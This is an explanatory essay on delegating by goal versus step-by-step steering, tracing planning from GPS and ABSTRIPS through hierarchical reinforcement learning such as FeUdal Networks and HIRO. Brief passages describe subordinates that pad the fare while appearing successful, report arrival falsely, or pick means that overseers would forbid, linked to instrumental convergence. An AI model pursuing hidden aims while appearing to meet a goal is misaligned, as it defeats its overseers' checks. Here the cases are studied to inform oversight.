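# Delegating by goal: when a subordinate can fill in the steps and when it cannot

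## What a subordinate needs before it can work from a goal

Anyone who directs someone else can name the result they want and leave the method open, or direct each step. Managers, army officers and parents do both. Engineers face the same choice when they build a robot or a software agent, because a machine can take either a destination or a stream of motor commands as input. The overseer is whoever or whatever gives the direction: a person, a program, or one part of a brain that trains another. The subordinate receives the direction and chooses the actions. A goal describes the outcome the overseer wants without saying how to achieve it. Steering means controlling the subordinate step by step, through instructions, ratings or rewards.

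Giving a goal saves the overseer a lot of work, but only some subordinates can use one. A drive to an airport shows why.

### One drive and three drivers

Suppose a passenger needs to get to the airport and could have any of three drivers. The first has lived in the city for years, so the passenger can say "the airport" and spend the rest of the trip reading. The second handles a car well and understands "second left" or "stay on this road until the bridge", but is new to the city and has no map, so the passenger has to supply the route. The third can turn the wheel and press the pedals on command but has no idea what a road or a destination is. The passenger has to call out every correction.

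| Driver | What the passenger supplies | Messages (invented figures) | What the passenger has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the city | The destination | 1 | Where to go |
| Knows roads and turns, has no map | The route | 20 | Where to go and the way there |
| Knows only wheel and pedals | Every correction | 18,000 | Where to go, the way there and how to drive |

The figures only illustrate scale. Twenty turns in thirty minutes is one instruction every minute and a half. Ten corrections a second for thirty minutes is 18,000. Nobody can speak that fast, so the passenger would have to do the driving with a second set of controls.

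Some real machines work like the second driver. *Conditional Driving from Natural Language Instructions* (2019) describes a vehicle that turns a passenger's spoken directions into a sequence of sub-tasks, then carries them out with steering and throttle. The passenger doesn't steer but still has to know the route and say where to turn.

### Working backwards from the destination

The first driver plans by backchaining. This means starting at the goal, finding what would achieve it, then finding what that requires, and carrying on until every requirement either holds already or can be met by a primitive action (the smallest step the driver can take without planning, such as turning the wheel). In a made-up city it goes like this:

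1. The passenger has to be at the terminal. Stopping in the drop-off lane would achieve that, so the car has to get to the drop-off lane.
2. The airport exit of the motorway leads to the drop-off lane, so the car has to be on the motorway, heading west.
3. A slip road on Mill Street leads onto the westbound motorway, so the car has to be on Mill Street.
4. A left turn at the end of the passenger's own street leads to Mill Street. The car already stands in that street, so the chain needs no further links.
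5. What remains is to get the car to the corner and round it, and the driver does that with wheel and pedals, out of habit.

The driver then carries out the chain in reverse order. Being on Mill Street and being on the motorway are subgoals, outcomes the driver pursues only because they help reach the goal.

In *Voluntary Action and Choice, and an Examination of Courage and Temperance*, the third book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. The doctor takes that end as given and asks what means would achieve it, then how to obtain those means, and so on back to the first step to take, which is the last one discovered. Aristotle adds that people give up the search when they reach something impossible, as when they need money and cannot get it.

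Its early formal statement is means-ends analysis, the method of the General Problem Solver (GPS), a computer program that Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon first developed in 1957. GPS compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference between them, and looks up which operators (actions that change a situation) reduce that kind of difference. If the chosen operator can't be applied yet, making it applicable becomes a new subgoal. Newell and Simon's example is also a drive: a parent wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car changes distance, but the car won't start. It needs a battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the parent has to tell the shop that one is needed and can do that by telephone. *Planning*, a set of lecture slides by Spector, takes the example from a textbook by Peter Norvig.

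Later planning programs described each action with three lists: the preconditions that must hold before the action, the conditions it makes true, and the conditions it makes false. The planner takes a condition from the goal and checks whether it already holds. If it doesn't, the planner looks for an action that makes it true, then works on that action's preconditions instead. Norvig (1991) states this rule in a one-sentence comment on a short function in *gps1.lisp*.

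Kjellerstrand's *GPS School problem in Picat* models the nursery-school drive as a program with six actions. Driving the son to school requires a working car, which requires the shop to install a battery. Before it does, the shop must know the problem and have the money. Telling the shop the problem requires contacting it, which requires its phone number, which requires a phone book. With a phone book, the program has a plan: look up the number, telephone, explain the problem, pay, let the shop install the battery, and drive. Without a phone book, it has no plan, even though the parent still has the car, the money and the son.

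The driver who knows the city has a further advantage over one who knows only wheel and pedals, and it concerns the size of the search. Say the driver can hold the wheel left, straight or right at each tenth of a second. Over thirty minutes that gives 3 to the power of 18,000 possible sequences, a number with more than 8,500 digits. With three ways out of each of 20 junctions there are about 3.5 billion routes, and a map rules out most of these at once. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, describes how planning programs exploit this. They first sketch a plan that is complete but vague, such as "locate piano, get money, buy piano", and only then fill in the drive to the store. So the concept of a junction does more than let the driver understand the passenger: without it the driver could not plan the trip in any reasonable time. (The sketch still has to be one that the lower level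 can carry out, which planning theorists can guarantee only under certain conditions.)

The second driver can't backchain from being at the airport without knowing which road leads there. But the driver can say what information is missing and ask for it. Once the passenger says "left at the bank", the driver can treat that turn, which is one step in the passenger's plan, as a goal and backchain from it. To turn left, the car has to be in the left lane, and to get into that lane, it has to let the van go past.

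For the third driver no chain starts. "Airport" corresponds to nothing among wheel positions and pedal pressures, and neither does "left at the bank".

### Five conditions

The third driver fails the most basic requirement for delegation by goal. There are four other requirements, and a driver can fail any one of them while meeting the rest.

1. The subordinate needs the concept, a category in its world model in which the overseer can state the goal. (A world model is the subordinate's internal representation of what exists and of what its actions would lead to.) The driver who knows only wheel and pedals fails here.
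2. It needs a test of success. A driver who knows perfectly well what an airport is might stop at the freight depot, see runways and planes, and announce that they have arrived. Programmers have to write such tests out. The delivery robot of Poole and Mackworth, in *Hierarchical Control*, counts as having arrived when its straight-line distance from the target falls below a threshold, and a car with that test could report success from the wrong side of the perimeter fence.
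3. It needs an adequate world model. A driver who remembers the city as it was ten years ago plans a faultless route over a bridge that has since closed.
4. It needs knowledge of the unstated requirements, the things the overseer wants of the plan or the outcome but did not say. A driver arrives on time by doing twice the speed limit, because nobody mentioned the law.
5. It needs the motive to pursue what the overseer meant. A driver who charges by the kilometre knows the short way, knows that the passenger would want it, and takes the long one.

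In the first three cases, the passenger notices the failure because he ends up in the wrong place or arrives late. The driver who speeds and the driver who pads the fare both get the passenger to the right terminal in time for the flight, so an overseer who checks only whether the subordinate reached the goal will count both trips as successes. The two drivers also need different remedies. A sentence about speed limits corrects a driver who hadn't thought of them, but the driver who pads the fare isn't missing any information the passenger could supply.

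Stating every requirement quickly becomes a job of its own, as Kjellerstrand's program shows. In the plan that works, the parent gives all the money to the repair shop. The goal didn't require keeping any, so the program counts this as a solution. When Kjellerstrand adds "have money" to the goal, the program finds no plan, because the only way to mend the car uses up the money. The parent presumably had some view about the money all along, but that view doesn't affect the plan until someone writes it down. The parent then has to decide whether the money or the school matters more.

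The order of the steps can also go unstated. Cohen's example is a person who has to paint a ladder and a ceiling. The ceiling has to come first, because nobody can stand on a freshly painted ladder. The problem is often stated as if the two jobs were independent, so the planner has to infer the order from the fact that painting a ceiling requires a usable ladder. A passenger who wants to pick up a suitcase at the office and catch a plane relies on the same inference.

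World models have similar gaps, because no description of an action lists all its effects. The early planner STRIPS assumed that anything an action's description left out stayed the same. In Spector's counterexample, pushing a saucer also moves the cup sitting on it. Nobody can list all of an action's preconditions either, because endless circumstances could stop it from working. Human drivers cope because they share much background knowledge with their passengers. An overseer can easily overestimate how much of that knowledge a given subordinate shares.

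### A missing concept and a missing fact

Neither the second driver nor the third can reach the airport unaided, but the second lacks only information, which the passenger can supply by handing over a map. This driver already knows what a road is and what it means for one road to lead to another, and so can use the facts on the map. The third driver lacks these concepts, so the map would not help.

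The nursery-school program shows the difference fairly precisely. Its rules include the condition "know phone number", and when that condition is false, the program can pursue it as a subgoal. If there is no phone book, the search fails, but the point of failure is identifiable and can be fixed by adding one line to the starting situation. If the rules had no such condition, the program could not have used the number even if it were supplied.

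The General Problem Solver (GPS) used a general method, but the method could do nothing until programmers supplied the concepts for a subject. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, explains that the core of the program deals only with "objects" and "operators" in the abstract. For symbolic logic, programmers had to add a separate part that specified what counts as a difference between two logical expressions, which operators exist, and which of them reduce which differences. The core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory, the logic part another 2,100, and the part for a river-crossing puzzle about missionaries and cannibals 900. Once the logic part was in place, GPS could take a new logic problem as input, but a new subject required more programming.

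Self-driving research took a similar step in 2019. Robohub's *Bringing human-like reasoning to driverless car navigation* reports that earlier models, which learned to steer by watching a human driver, could follow a road safely but had no destination. The new system learned from camera images together with a map, and could drive to a chosen place. VentureBeat (2019) quotes Alexander Amini, an MIT graduate student and first author of the paper on the system, as saying that the car could navigate roads it had never seen if someone downloaded a new map for it. In an unfamiliar town, the new system lacked information that a map could supply. A map would presumably not have helped the older models, which needed a different design and new training before they could use a destination.

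The line between fact and concept is not perfectly sharp. How hard a missing concept is to teach depends on how far it is from the concepts the subordinate already has. A driver who has never seen a map but understands roads and turns can probably learn to read one in a few minutes, since a map shows things the driver can already name. The third driver would have to learn what a road is first, and talk about wheel angles seems unlikely to teach that quickly.

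### What the overseer gives up either way

A goal still applies when something unexpected happens, but a list of turns may not. If an accident closes the motorway halfway through the trip, the driver who knows the city takes another road, and the passenger may not notice. Cohen makes the same point with a rover on a distant planet, which must compare what it finds with what its plan predicted and work out a new route when the two disagree. The second driver has to stop and ask, and the trip then depends on whether the passenger knows a detour.

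A subordinate given only a goal also chooses the means. Kjellerstrand's file contains one more rule from Norvig's book, switched off, under which a taxi takes the son to school in exchange for the money. With that rule switched on, the shortest plan has one action instead of six: the planner calls the taxi and leaves the car broken. The parent might be delighted, or might need the car at noon. The goal "son at school" doesn't specify whether the car must be fixed, so that decision falls within the planner's discretion, the range of decisions a subordinate may take without asking. A more capable subordinate has more means to choose from, including some the overseer has never thought of and would have forbidden. Some subgoals, such as acquiring money, are useful for so many goals that AI theorists expect very different systems to pursue them, which they call instrumental convergence.

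An overseer who steers keeps the choice of means. A passenger who directs every movement of the wheel decides the car's speed and route, so the driver doesn't need to know what an airport is, be able to tell when they have arrived, have a map or know traffic law. Of the five conditions, only a minimal version of the last still applies, a willingness to do as told. Other arrangements fall in between. The passenger can say "the airport, but not through the tunnel", which gives a goal but withholds one decision, or can give the route and let the driver choose the lanes. Cohen warns planners against both too much detail and too little, using two dinner plans as examples. One lists unfolding the napkin and finding matches for the candles as separate steps, and the other consists of sitting down somewhere and having food. The warning applies equally to overseers.

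Steering requires the passenger's attention for all 18,000 corrections, and each correction has to be prompt. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about seven metres in half a second, so a passenger who reacts half a second late is correcting for a stretch of road the car has already left. Steering also limits the car to the passenger's own skill and knowledge, which is harder to overcome with effort. A passenger who cannot drive gains nothing from full control of the wheel, and one who doesn't know the city will direct even an excellent driver down the wrong road.

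## A delivery robot without a map, and when an abstract plan can be carried out

One machine can contain both arrangements, with one part handing over goals and another steering. The delivery robot in Poole and Mackworth's textbook is a small example. *Hierarchical Control* describes a robot that moves at constant speed and cannot stop. At each step it goes straight, turns left or turns right. It has no map, but it has a sensor for its position and heading, and one whisker that points forward and to the right and detects contact with an obstacle.

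Poole and Mackworth split the delivery robot's controller into three layers, because a single program that reasoned about everything would react too slowly to obstacles. Each layer oversees the one below it.

| Layer | Order it receives | Order it passes down | Report it sends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A list of named places | Coordinates and a limit on the number of steps | None |
| Middle | Coordinates and the limit | Left, right or straight | Arrived or not |
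| Bottom | Left, right or straight | Movement of the wheels | Position, heading, whisker on or off |

### One delivery

The sample plan sends the robot to a place called o109, then to storage, back to o109 and on to o103. In AIPython (2025), the code that accompanies the textbook, the top layer looks up the coordinates of o109, (100, 10), and passes them to the middle layer with a limit of 200 steps.

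The robot starts at (0, 0) facing north, so the target lies to its right. The middle layer orders five right turns of 18 degrees, which leave the robot facing due east, and then twelve one-unit steps straight ahead. The whisker then touches a wall, and four left turns free it. The middle layer then orders a right turn towards the target, the whisker touches the wall again, and the robot works its way along the wall to the end by alternating left and right turns. It gets round a second wall in much the same way. Once the robot is within two units of (100, 10), the middle layer reports that it has arrived, and the top layer looks up the coordinates of storage.

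The name "storage" has meaning only in the top layer, where the whisker has none. Each layer translates the order into terms the next layer can use, so the bottom layer can steer the robot to storage even though, like the driver who knows only wheel and pedals, it has no representation of a destination. This works because the programmers wrote the table of coordinates and the steering rule in advance.

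The top layer gives the middle layer a goal, and the middle layer steers the bottom one. The middle layer follows a fixed rule rather than backchaining from its goal. It turns left if the whisker is touching something and otherwise heads for the target.

### A box with its only exit behind the robot

AIPython includes a layout in which this rule fails. A corridor leads east into a large closed box, and the target lies beyond the box's far wall. The robot drives through the corridor and across the box to the far wall. It turns left along the wall, but heads for the target again whenever its whisker stops touching the wall, so it stays inside. To reach the target, it would have to drive away from it, back through the corridor, and then around the outside of the box.

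The whisker's reading at any one moment isn't enough to determine when the robot can safely stop following the wall. *Exercises*, the chapter's problem set on artint.info, suggests following the wall until the number of right turns equals the number of left turns. This requires a memory of past turns, which the middle layer doesn't have.

After 200 steps the middle layer gives up and reports "not arrived". The top layer would receive the same report in several other situations:

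- The target is more than 202 units away, too far to reach in 200 steps even across an empty floor.
- The robot is circling the target, just too far out to count as having arrived.
- The robot has crashed. The bottom layer sets a flag when this happens, but the middle layer never reads it and keeps sending steering orders until the steps run out.

In AIPython, the top layer prints the reported result and sends the robot to the next place on the list, whatever the result. A robot that never reached storage would still set off for o109, as if it had collected the parcel.

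The middle layer can also report success when the robot has not reached the target. If someone moves the target during the trip, the robot drives to the old position and passes the distance test, which works as written but uses out-of-date coordinates.

A longer report, such as "Blocked at (50, 5)", would help only if the top layer had some representation of walls. A top layer with a map could send the robot round the box through (0, 40) and (60, 40), and the middle layer could reach each point with the rule it already has.

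### Breaking down tasks and breaking down goals

The robot's top layer receives a finished list. Planning programs that produce such lists themselves usually start from stored knowledge about how large jobs break into smaller ones. Programmers can write this knowledge in two ways.

A hierarchical task network repeatedly breaks a named task into named subtasks until only actions remain. The names don't have to refer to any state of the world. In *Hierarchical Goal Networks for Adaptive AI Systems*, Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues compare this to a recipe that describes how to prepare a dish without listing the ingredients or relating them to a particular kitchen. A hierarchical goal network breaks a goal into subgoals, each a condition that the planner can check, such as having a given ingredient.

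*Hierarchical Goal Networks and Goal-Driven Autonomy* (Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from parcel delivery. To move a crate between cities, one method lists three subgoals, which are to have the crate at the first airport, then at the second airport, then at its final address. To reach the first subgoal, another method requires the truck to be where the crate is, the crate to be in the truck, the truck to be at the airport, and the crate to be at the airport. If the crate is already at the airport, the planner skips the first stage. A task network with the task "take the crate to the airport" needs a separate instruction for that case.

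The difference showed up in a route-finding test by Shivashankar and colleagues. Their goal planner needed one method, while SHOP2, a leading task planner, needed three, including one for a traveller already at the destination. Task planners also depend heavily on the people who write the methods. SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, was eliminated from the 2000 International Planning Competition after its developers misdescribed one of the problem domains.

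Goals alone didn't make the planner efficient, though. On maps of three cities with 10 to 100 locations each, the basic goal planner and SHOP2 both solved only the smallest problems. A version of the goal planner with a heuristic, a rough estimate of how far a situation is from the goal, solved every problem quickly. A planner can calculate this estimate for a condition like "crate at airport", but not from a task name alone. In principle the two kinds of network are equally expressive, provided that the task methods may refer to the state of the world. Roberts and colleagues prefer goals for practical reasons, including that someone can check afterwards whether the condition holds.

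A planner that keeps all the levels can also match the detail of its orders to the subordinate's skill. NOAH, which Earl Sacerdoti built around 1975, planned assembly work for a human apprentice. According to Cohen, it could give a trained engineer the single instruction to bolt the mounting bracket to the frame, and give a novice the separate steps.

### Subgoals that undo each other

So far the subgoals could be achieved one after another without interfering with each other. The standard counterexample is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman described in his 1973 MIT thesis. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The goal has two parts, to have A on B and to have B on C.

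Sussman's program HACKER relied on what he called the linear assumption, that a planner can achieve the parts of a goal one at a time in any order and repair whatever goes wrong. This shortcut is useful because it avoids searching through every order, and ten subgoals have more than three million, but here both orders fail.

| Move | A on B first | B on C first | A cleared first |
|---|---|---|---|
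| 1 | C to the table | B onto C (part achieved) | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B (part achieved) | B to the table (part undone) | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table (part undone) | C to the table | A onto B (finished) |
| 4 | B onto C | B onto C | |
| 5 | A onto B (finished) | A onto B (finished) | |

In the first column, the planner puts A on B, but then it has to move B, which it can't do while A is on top. In the second, it puts B on C while C is still on A, so it has to take the pile apart again to get at A. HACKER ends up with a plan of five moves.

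The three-move plan starts on "A on B" by clearing A, then does all of "B on C", then returns to finish "A on B". HACKER can't find this plan because it only reorders goals at the same level, and "clear A" is one level down. INTERPLAN, which Austin Tate wrote in Edinburgh in 1974, finds it by moving "clear A" ahead of both main goals. NOAH instead leaves the order open until it detects a conflict.

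An overseer who gives "A on B" to one worker and "B on C" to another could get two truthful reports of success and no tower, even if both goals are perfectly clear. Someone has to know that the first job involves clearing A, and that this step has to come before the second job.

### When every abstract plan can be filled in

An abstract plan can also turn out to be impossible once the planner works out the details. Cohen illustrates this with ABSTRIPS, a program that plans in levels. A person first ranks the preconditions of each action by intuition, and the program adjusts the ranking. ABSTRIPS then plans with only the most important preconditions before adding the others. Asked for a cup of coffee, it finds two plans at the top level, making coffee or buying it ready-made. One level down, making coffee requires a grinder, but there is none in the house and no shop sells one. ABSTRIPS therefore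 returns to the top level and plans to buy the coffee. It does this before planning details such as getting beans or boiling water.

In *The Downward Refinement Property*, Bacchus and Yang (1991) named the condition under which a planner never has to go back like this. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a concrete solution exists, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one without returning to a higher level. The coffee hierarchy lacks the property because a concrete solution exists, but the planner cannot refine one of the two abstract plans into a concrete plan. Bacchus and Yang also found conditions that guarantee the property in hierarchies of the ABSTRIPS kind. A program can check these conditions quickly, though a hierarchy that fails the check may still have the property.

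The savings are large when the property holds. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that, under favourable assumptions, the search grows in proportion to the length of the solution instead of exponentially. Take a plan of eight actions with three options at each step. A direct search has 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, sequences to try. Suppose instead that the planner starts with a one-step plan and doubles its length at each of three levels. It then has one gap to fill at the first level, two at the second and four at the third, or seven in all. Each gap takes two actions, so there are nine sequences to try per gap and 63 in total.

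That calculation assumes that the gaps are independent. If the four gaps at the last level interfere with each other, as the goals in the block problem do, the planner may have to solve them together, which would bring the figure back to 6,561.

It also assumes that no abstract plan is a dead end. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, drop this second assumption. They treat the search as a tree in which each abstract plan branches into its possible refinements, and each refinement has the same probability, p, of being refinable further. When p is 1, the hierarchy has the downward refinement property. When p is lower, the planner can follow a branch down several levels before reaching a dead end and having to backtrack.

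*The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* (Bacchus and Yang, 1992) shows that abstraction speeds up the search considerably when p is very high or very low, but not necessarily when p is in between. A low p probably helps because the search recognises dead ends sooner and wastes less time on them. Suppose each plan has three possible refinements. If p is 0.1, a plan has on average only 0.3 refinements that lead any further, so a hopeless branch usually ends within a level or two. If p is close to 1, few branches are hopeless. If p is around one third, each plan has on average one refinement that leads further, so the search can follow a hopeless branch for many levels before it fails.

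The model assumes that at least one branch reaches the bottom, so it isn't evidence that an overseer should welcome plans that mostly fail. In experiments with ABSTRIPS and a related planner, abstraction helped only in hierarchies where the planner could refine most abstract plans, and in some of the others it made the search slower than planning without it. The analysis suggests that a human overseer loses much more time when a subordinate discovers in the last week of a project that the plan was never feasible than when a subordinate objects on the first day.

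### Describing an order by the outcomes within reach

To avoid late surprises, a planner needs a description of what a high-level action can achieve before it works out the details. There are usually many ways to carry out the action, and they end in different situations, so an approach called angelic semantics describes the action by the set of all situations that at least one of those ways would reach. It is called "angelic" because the planner assumes that whoever fills in the details will choose in its favour, rather than against it as an adversary would.

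The exact set is often too complicated to compute, so the planner works with two approximations. The lower one contains only situations that the action can definitely reach, and the upper one leaves out only situations that it definitely can't. This allows three verdicts on an abstract plan:

1. If the plan's lower set contains a situation that satisfies the goal, some way of carrying out the plan works. The planner can commit to the plan and leave the details for later.
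2. If not even the upper set contains such a situation, every way of carrying out the plan fails. The planner can discard them all without looking at any of them.
3. Otherwise the planner has to work out more of the details before it can decide.

The delivery robot shows how this might work. The action "go to this point" can move it at most 202 units in 200 steps, wherever the walls are, so the upper set can be every point within 202 units. For the lower set, a cautious designer might include only points that have no wall near the straight line to them and are far enough away that the robot won't circle. The target behind the box is 72 units from the start, in the upper set but not the lower one, so the verdict is undecided. If the planner breaks the trip into three legs, by way of (0, 40) and (60, 40), each leg stays clear of the walls and the plan is proven. The planner needs the map for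 this, but it doesn't have to work out any of the steering.

Plans that pass the first test satisfy downward refinement, because passing means that a working refinement exists. But many other refinements of the same plan may fail. A planner that fills in the details itself can pick the one that works, while a separate subordinate with its own interests may pick another. The driver who charges by the kilometre, for example, may take a long route even though a short one is available. The passenger is safe with such a driver only if every route the driver might choose is acceptable, which is much harder to ensure.

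### A correct model and concepts fixed in advance

All these guarantees relate one description to another. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) explicitly compares two descriptions of the same agent, one high-level and one low-level, using a mapping between them. The mapping assigns a low-level program to each high-level action and a low-level formula to each high-level fact. The abstraction is sound if the two descriptions match step for step in a precise sense (a bisimulation). A plan that works in the high-level description then also has a low-level execution that works.

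For the delivery robot, "at storage" would map to "within two units of (101, 51)", and "go to storage" to the middle layer's steering rule. A high-level description in which "go to" always succeeds is unsound for this robot, as the box shows. A designer could repair the description by adding a precondition, such as that the way is clear. The proof would then hold for the walls in the low-level description. If someone puts a filing cabinet in the corridor overnight, the robot gets stuck even though the proof is still valid, because the cabinet isn't in that description.

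The mapping also assumes that somebody has already chosen which actions and facts the high-level description contains. An exercise on artint.info shows how much that choice leaves out. Readers list everything on their desk and then find twenty things they missed, such as the part of the stapler that bends the staples. A robot that tidies the desk can leave that part out of its description, but a robot that repairs staplers can't. In terms of the five conditions, these proofs take the concept and the world model as given, and they don't cover requirements that nobody wrote into the goal.

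Designers face a further difficulty if they want the lower level to learn its skills instead of following hand-written rules. Roberts and colleagues describe work from 2022 on "goal skills", which a program learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). Each skill has a symbolic label for when it applies and what it brings about, so a human expert can guide the learning and a planner can chain the skills like any other actions. Follow-up work in 2023 ordered goals and environments by difficulty to give the learner a training schedule. Roberts and colleagues call the results promising.

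Anyone who reads the delivery robot's steering rule can work out why it fails in the box. A learned skill usually has no such rule to read, so designers have to test whether its label is true. If a skill that opens most doors is labeled "opens doors", the planner will prove from that label that the robot can get through doors it cannot open.

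## Managers and workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

The planners described so far used subgoals and labels that somebody had defined in advance. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the overseer is a higher-level program called the manager, and the subordinate is a lower-level program called the worker. Both can learn at the same time, and when training starts the worker has not yet learned what any command means.

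In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. From this experience it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A discount factor slightly below 1 makes later rewards count less than immediate ones.

A single learner has trouble when rewards are rare. If a simulated robot gets a reward only at the end of a maze, it has to reach the end by chance before it can learn anything, and then work out which of its many movements helped. A manager can reward the worker for intermediate results, so the worker can start learning before it reaches the end.

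### Learning what a command means

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a chain of managers modelled on a feudal estate. Each manager sets tasks for the sub-manager below, rewards or punishes that sub-manager, and has to satisfy the manager above. Only the lowest level acts in the world.

Under reward hiding, a manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out a command, even if the command was a mistake. A sub-manager that fails to carry it out gets no reward, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's goal. This lets the lower levels become good at simple tasks while the upper levels are still giving bad commands, and before the system has ever reached its main goal.

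Under information hiding, each level has access only to the detail it needs. A sub-manager has no information about the task its manager received from above, and a manager has no information about how its sub-manager carried out an order. A manager does need information about when a task counts as done and what it cost.

Each level learns which choices earn reward under which command, so nobody has to explain the commands. After training, a command's meaning consists of its effect on those choices. Reward can therefore teach a subordinate the concepts in which the overseer states goals, which a map can't do for the driver who knows only wheel and pedals. But for a long period during training, the commands don't work.

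Dayan and Hinton tested the idea in a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a hidden target. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on down to the 1,024 single squares, with a manager for each region. Most managers could order a move north, south, east or west to a neighbouring region, or a search of the current region. The top level could only order a search, and the bottom level could only move. Each manager kept estimates of how long the path would be after each order. It updated an estimate only if the levels below had obeyed, so that it did not attribute the results of disobedience to the order.

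Dayan and Hinton compared this system with ordinary "flat" Q-learning, in which one learner keeps such estimates for single moves. The feudal system was slower at first because it wasted many moves on impossible orders and on searches in the wrong region. Later it learned much faster, because it could send the agent to another part of the maze without exploring every square on the way. When they moved the target, the same pattern returned. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old place, but it had already learned how to get around the maze. Its advantage also appeared earlier in more complex mazes. They warn that they made little effort to tune either learner, so the size of the difference doesn't mean much.

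The design has problems that recur in later systems. Each sub-manager has to learn to carry out every command its manager might give, including useless ones. Coarse information can also make a task impossible to learn. If a wall runs through one quarter of the maze, whether "go east" succeeds there depends on which side of the wall the agent is on, but the manager is told only which quarter the agent is in. The soundness proofs for abstract plans are meant to rule out this kind of mismatch, but a learned hierarchy has no such proof.

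### Menus of skills and directions to move in

A manager can also direct a worker without stating a goal. In the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh set out in 1999, the higher level chooses from a set of policies called options. Each option has a stopping condition, and when it stops, the higher level chooses again. The manager has one possible order per option, and none has to describe an outcome.

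Designers would like a program to discover useful options by itself. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) report in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that such programs tend to end up at one of two extremes. One is full delegation, where a single option solves the whole task and the manager has nothing to decide. The other is full steering, where the manager switches options at every step and micromanages the behaviour. Designers usually have to add extra terms to the training objective to keep the program between the two.

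FeUdal Networks, which Vezhnevets and colleagues built at DeepMind, returns to explicit goals. Its manager learns its own summary of the situation and sets a direction in which that summary should change over about the next ten steps. The worker's reward for following the goal is the cosine of the angle between the requested direction and the actual one. If the goal is the equivalent of "east", a change due east earns 1, north-east about 0.71, north 0 and west −1, however large the change is. Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to exact destinations because a worker can follow a direction more reliably, and because the same direction can be useful in many places. In the game Seaquest, one such direction made the worker bring the submarine up for air.

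The manager learns only from the game's reward. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose not to train both levels as one network, because the manager's output would then have become just another internal signal, with no meaning as a goal. A version they did train this way performed considerably worse.

On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly traps and few rewards, a comparable network without a hierarchy took more than 300 million training steps to clear the first room, which is worth 400 points, and made no further progress until about 900 million. FeUdal Networks cleared the room in under 200 million steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. Two of its subgoals roughly matched a ladder and a key that other researchers had earlier picked out by hand. The learning curves average the five best runs, so they indicate what the system can achieve rather than its typical performance. On Seaquest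 and Breakout, the network without a hierarchy did best, probably because those games reward short-term play.

### When yesterday's command means something else

A direction in a learned summary can't guide the worker until the manager has learned a useful summary. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this delay by stating goals in the robot's own measurements. Their system, HIRO, controls a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". At fixed intervals the manager requests a change in the robot's position and the position of its limbs. The worker's reward after each step is minus the distance between the state requested and the state reached:

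reward = −‖s + g − s′‖

Here s is the state before the step, g is the requested change and s′ is the state after the step.

Suppose the robot stands at (0, 0) and the manager requests the change (3, 4), which means three units east and four north. If we ignore the limbs, the target is five units away.

- If the worker stays where it is, its reward is −5.
- If it gets to (3, 0), four units remain and its reward is −4.
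- If it gets to (3, 4), its reward is 0, the maximum.

After each step, HIRO subtracts the distance already covered from the request, so the target stays in place. When the robot reaches (3, 0), the request is (0, 4). The worker gets useful feedback from its first step, long before the robot receives any reward from the task.

The manager has a harder job, because the worker's response to a given command changes as the worker learns. To save time, HIRO stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. An early record might show that the manager requested (3, 4), the robot stumbled to (0, −1), and the task gave no reward. Later in training, the worker walks to (3, 4) when given the same command. The record is still accurate, but training on it teaches the manager that (3, 4) is a bad command.

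HIRO therefore relabels old records. It keeps the movements, the outcome and the task reward, but replaces the request with one that would make the current worker move in the same way. It tries ten candidates: the original request, the change that happened, and eight random variations around that change. For each one, it adds up the squared differences between the recorded movements and those the current worker would make. It then keeps the candidate with the smallest sum. If (0, −1) is chosen, the record now shows that requesting (0, −1) took the robot to (0, −1) and earned nothing, which the manager can learn from.

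After ten million training steps, HIRO's best policies got the ant to the end of a U-shaped maze in 99 percent of attempts. They succeeded in 92 percent when the ant had to push a block out of its way, and in 66 percent when it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across. A single-level learner made almost no progress. Nachum and colleagues also tested FeUdal Networks, which scored zero on all three tasks, but they had to reconstruct it without the original code.

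Relabelling made a clear difference only on the two tasks with blocks. Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which keeps the meaning of every command fixed. This hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where the ant needs different skills at different stages, but improved it on an easier task of collecting apples and avoiding bombs. They take the improvement as a sign that relabelling is still imperfect. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) explains that the current worker can't reproduce the old movements exactly under any command, and the errors accumulate over the following steps.

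### What the manager is able to ask for

The manager can set only goals that its goal format can express. Suppose the format contained only the robot's east–west coordinate. The U-shaped maze starts and ends at about the same east–west position, so the command "go to the end" would be identical to "stay at the start", and the worker would earn full reward by standing still. The manager could send the robot to the bend but couldn't specify which arm to come back along. More training would not help, because no available command distinguishes the two arms.

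A format that contains everything the robot senses avoids this problem, but if the robot uses a camera, the manager has to produce a complete image of the target scene. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a format in between and worked out how much reward the robot can lose when the format is poor.

Their simplest theorem covers commands that last one step. Take any situation and any primitive action. Some command should make the worker do something with nearly the same consequences. Let ε be the largest remaining gap, measured as the difference between the probabilities of what happens next. The best manager limited to this format then loses at most

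2γR / (1 − γ)² × ε

in expected reward compared with the best possible policy, where γ is the discount factor and R is the largest reward in a single step. If ε is zero, the manager loses nothing. The format doesn't need a separate command for every action, only for every effect that an action can have.

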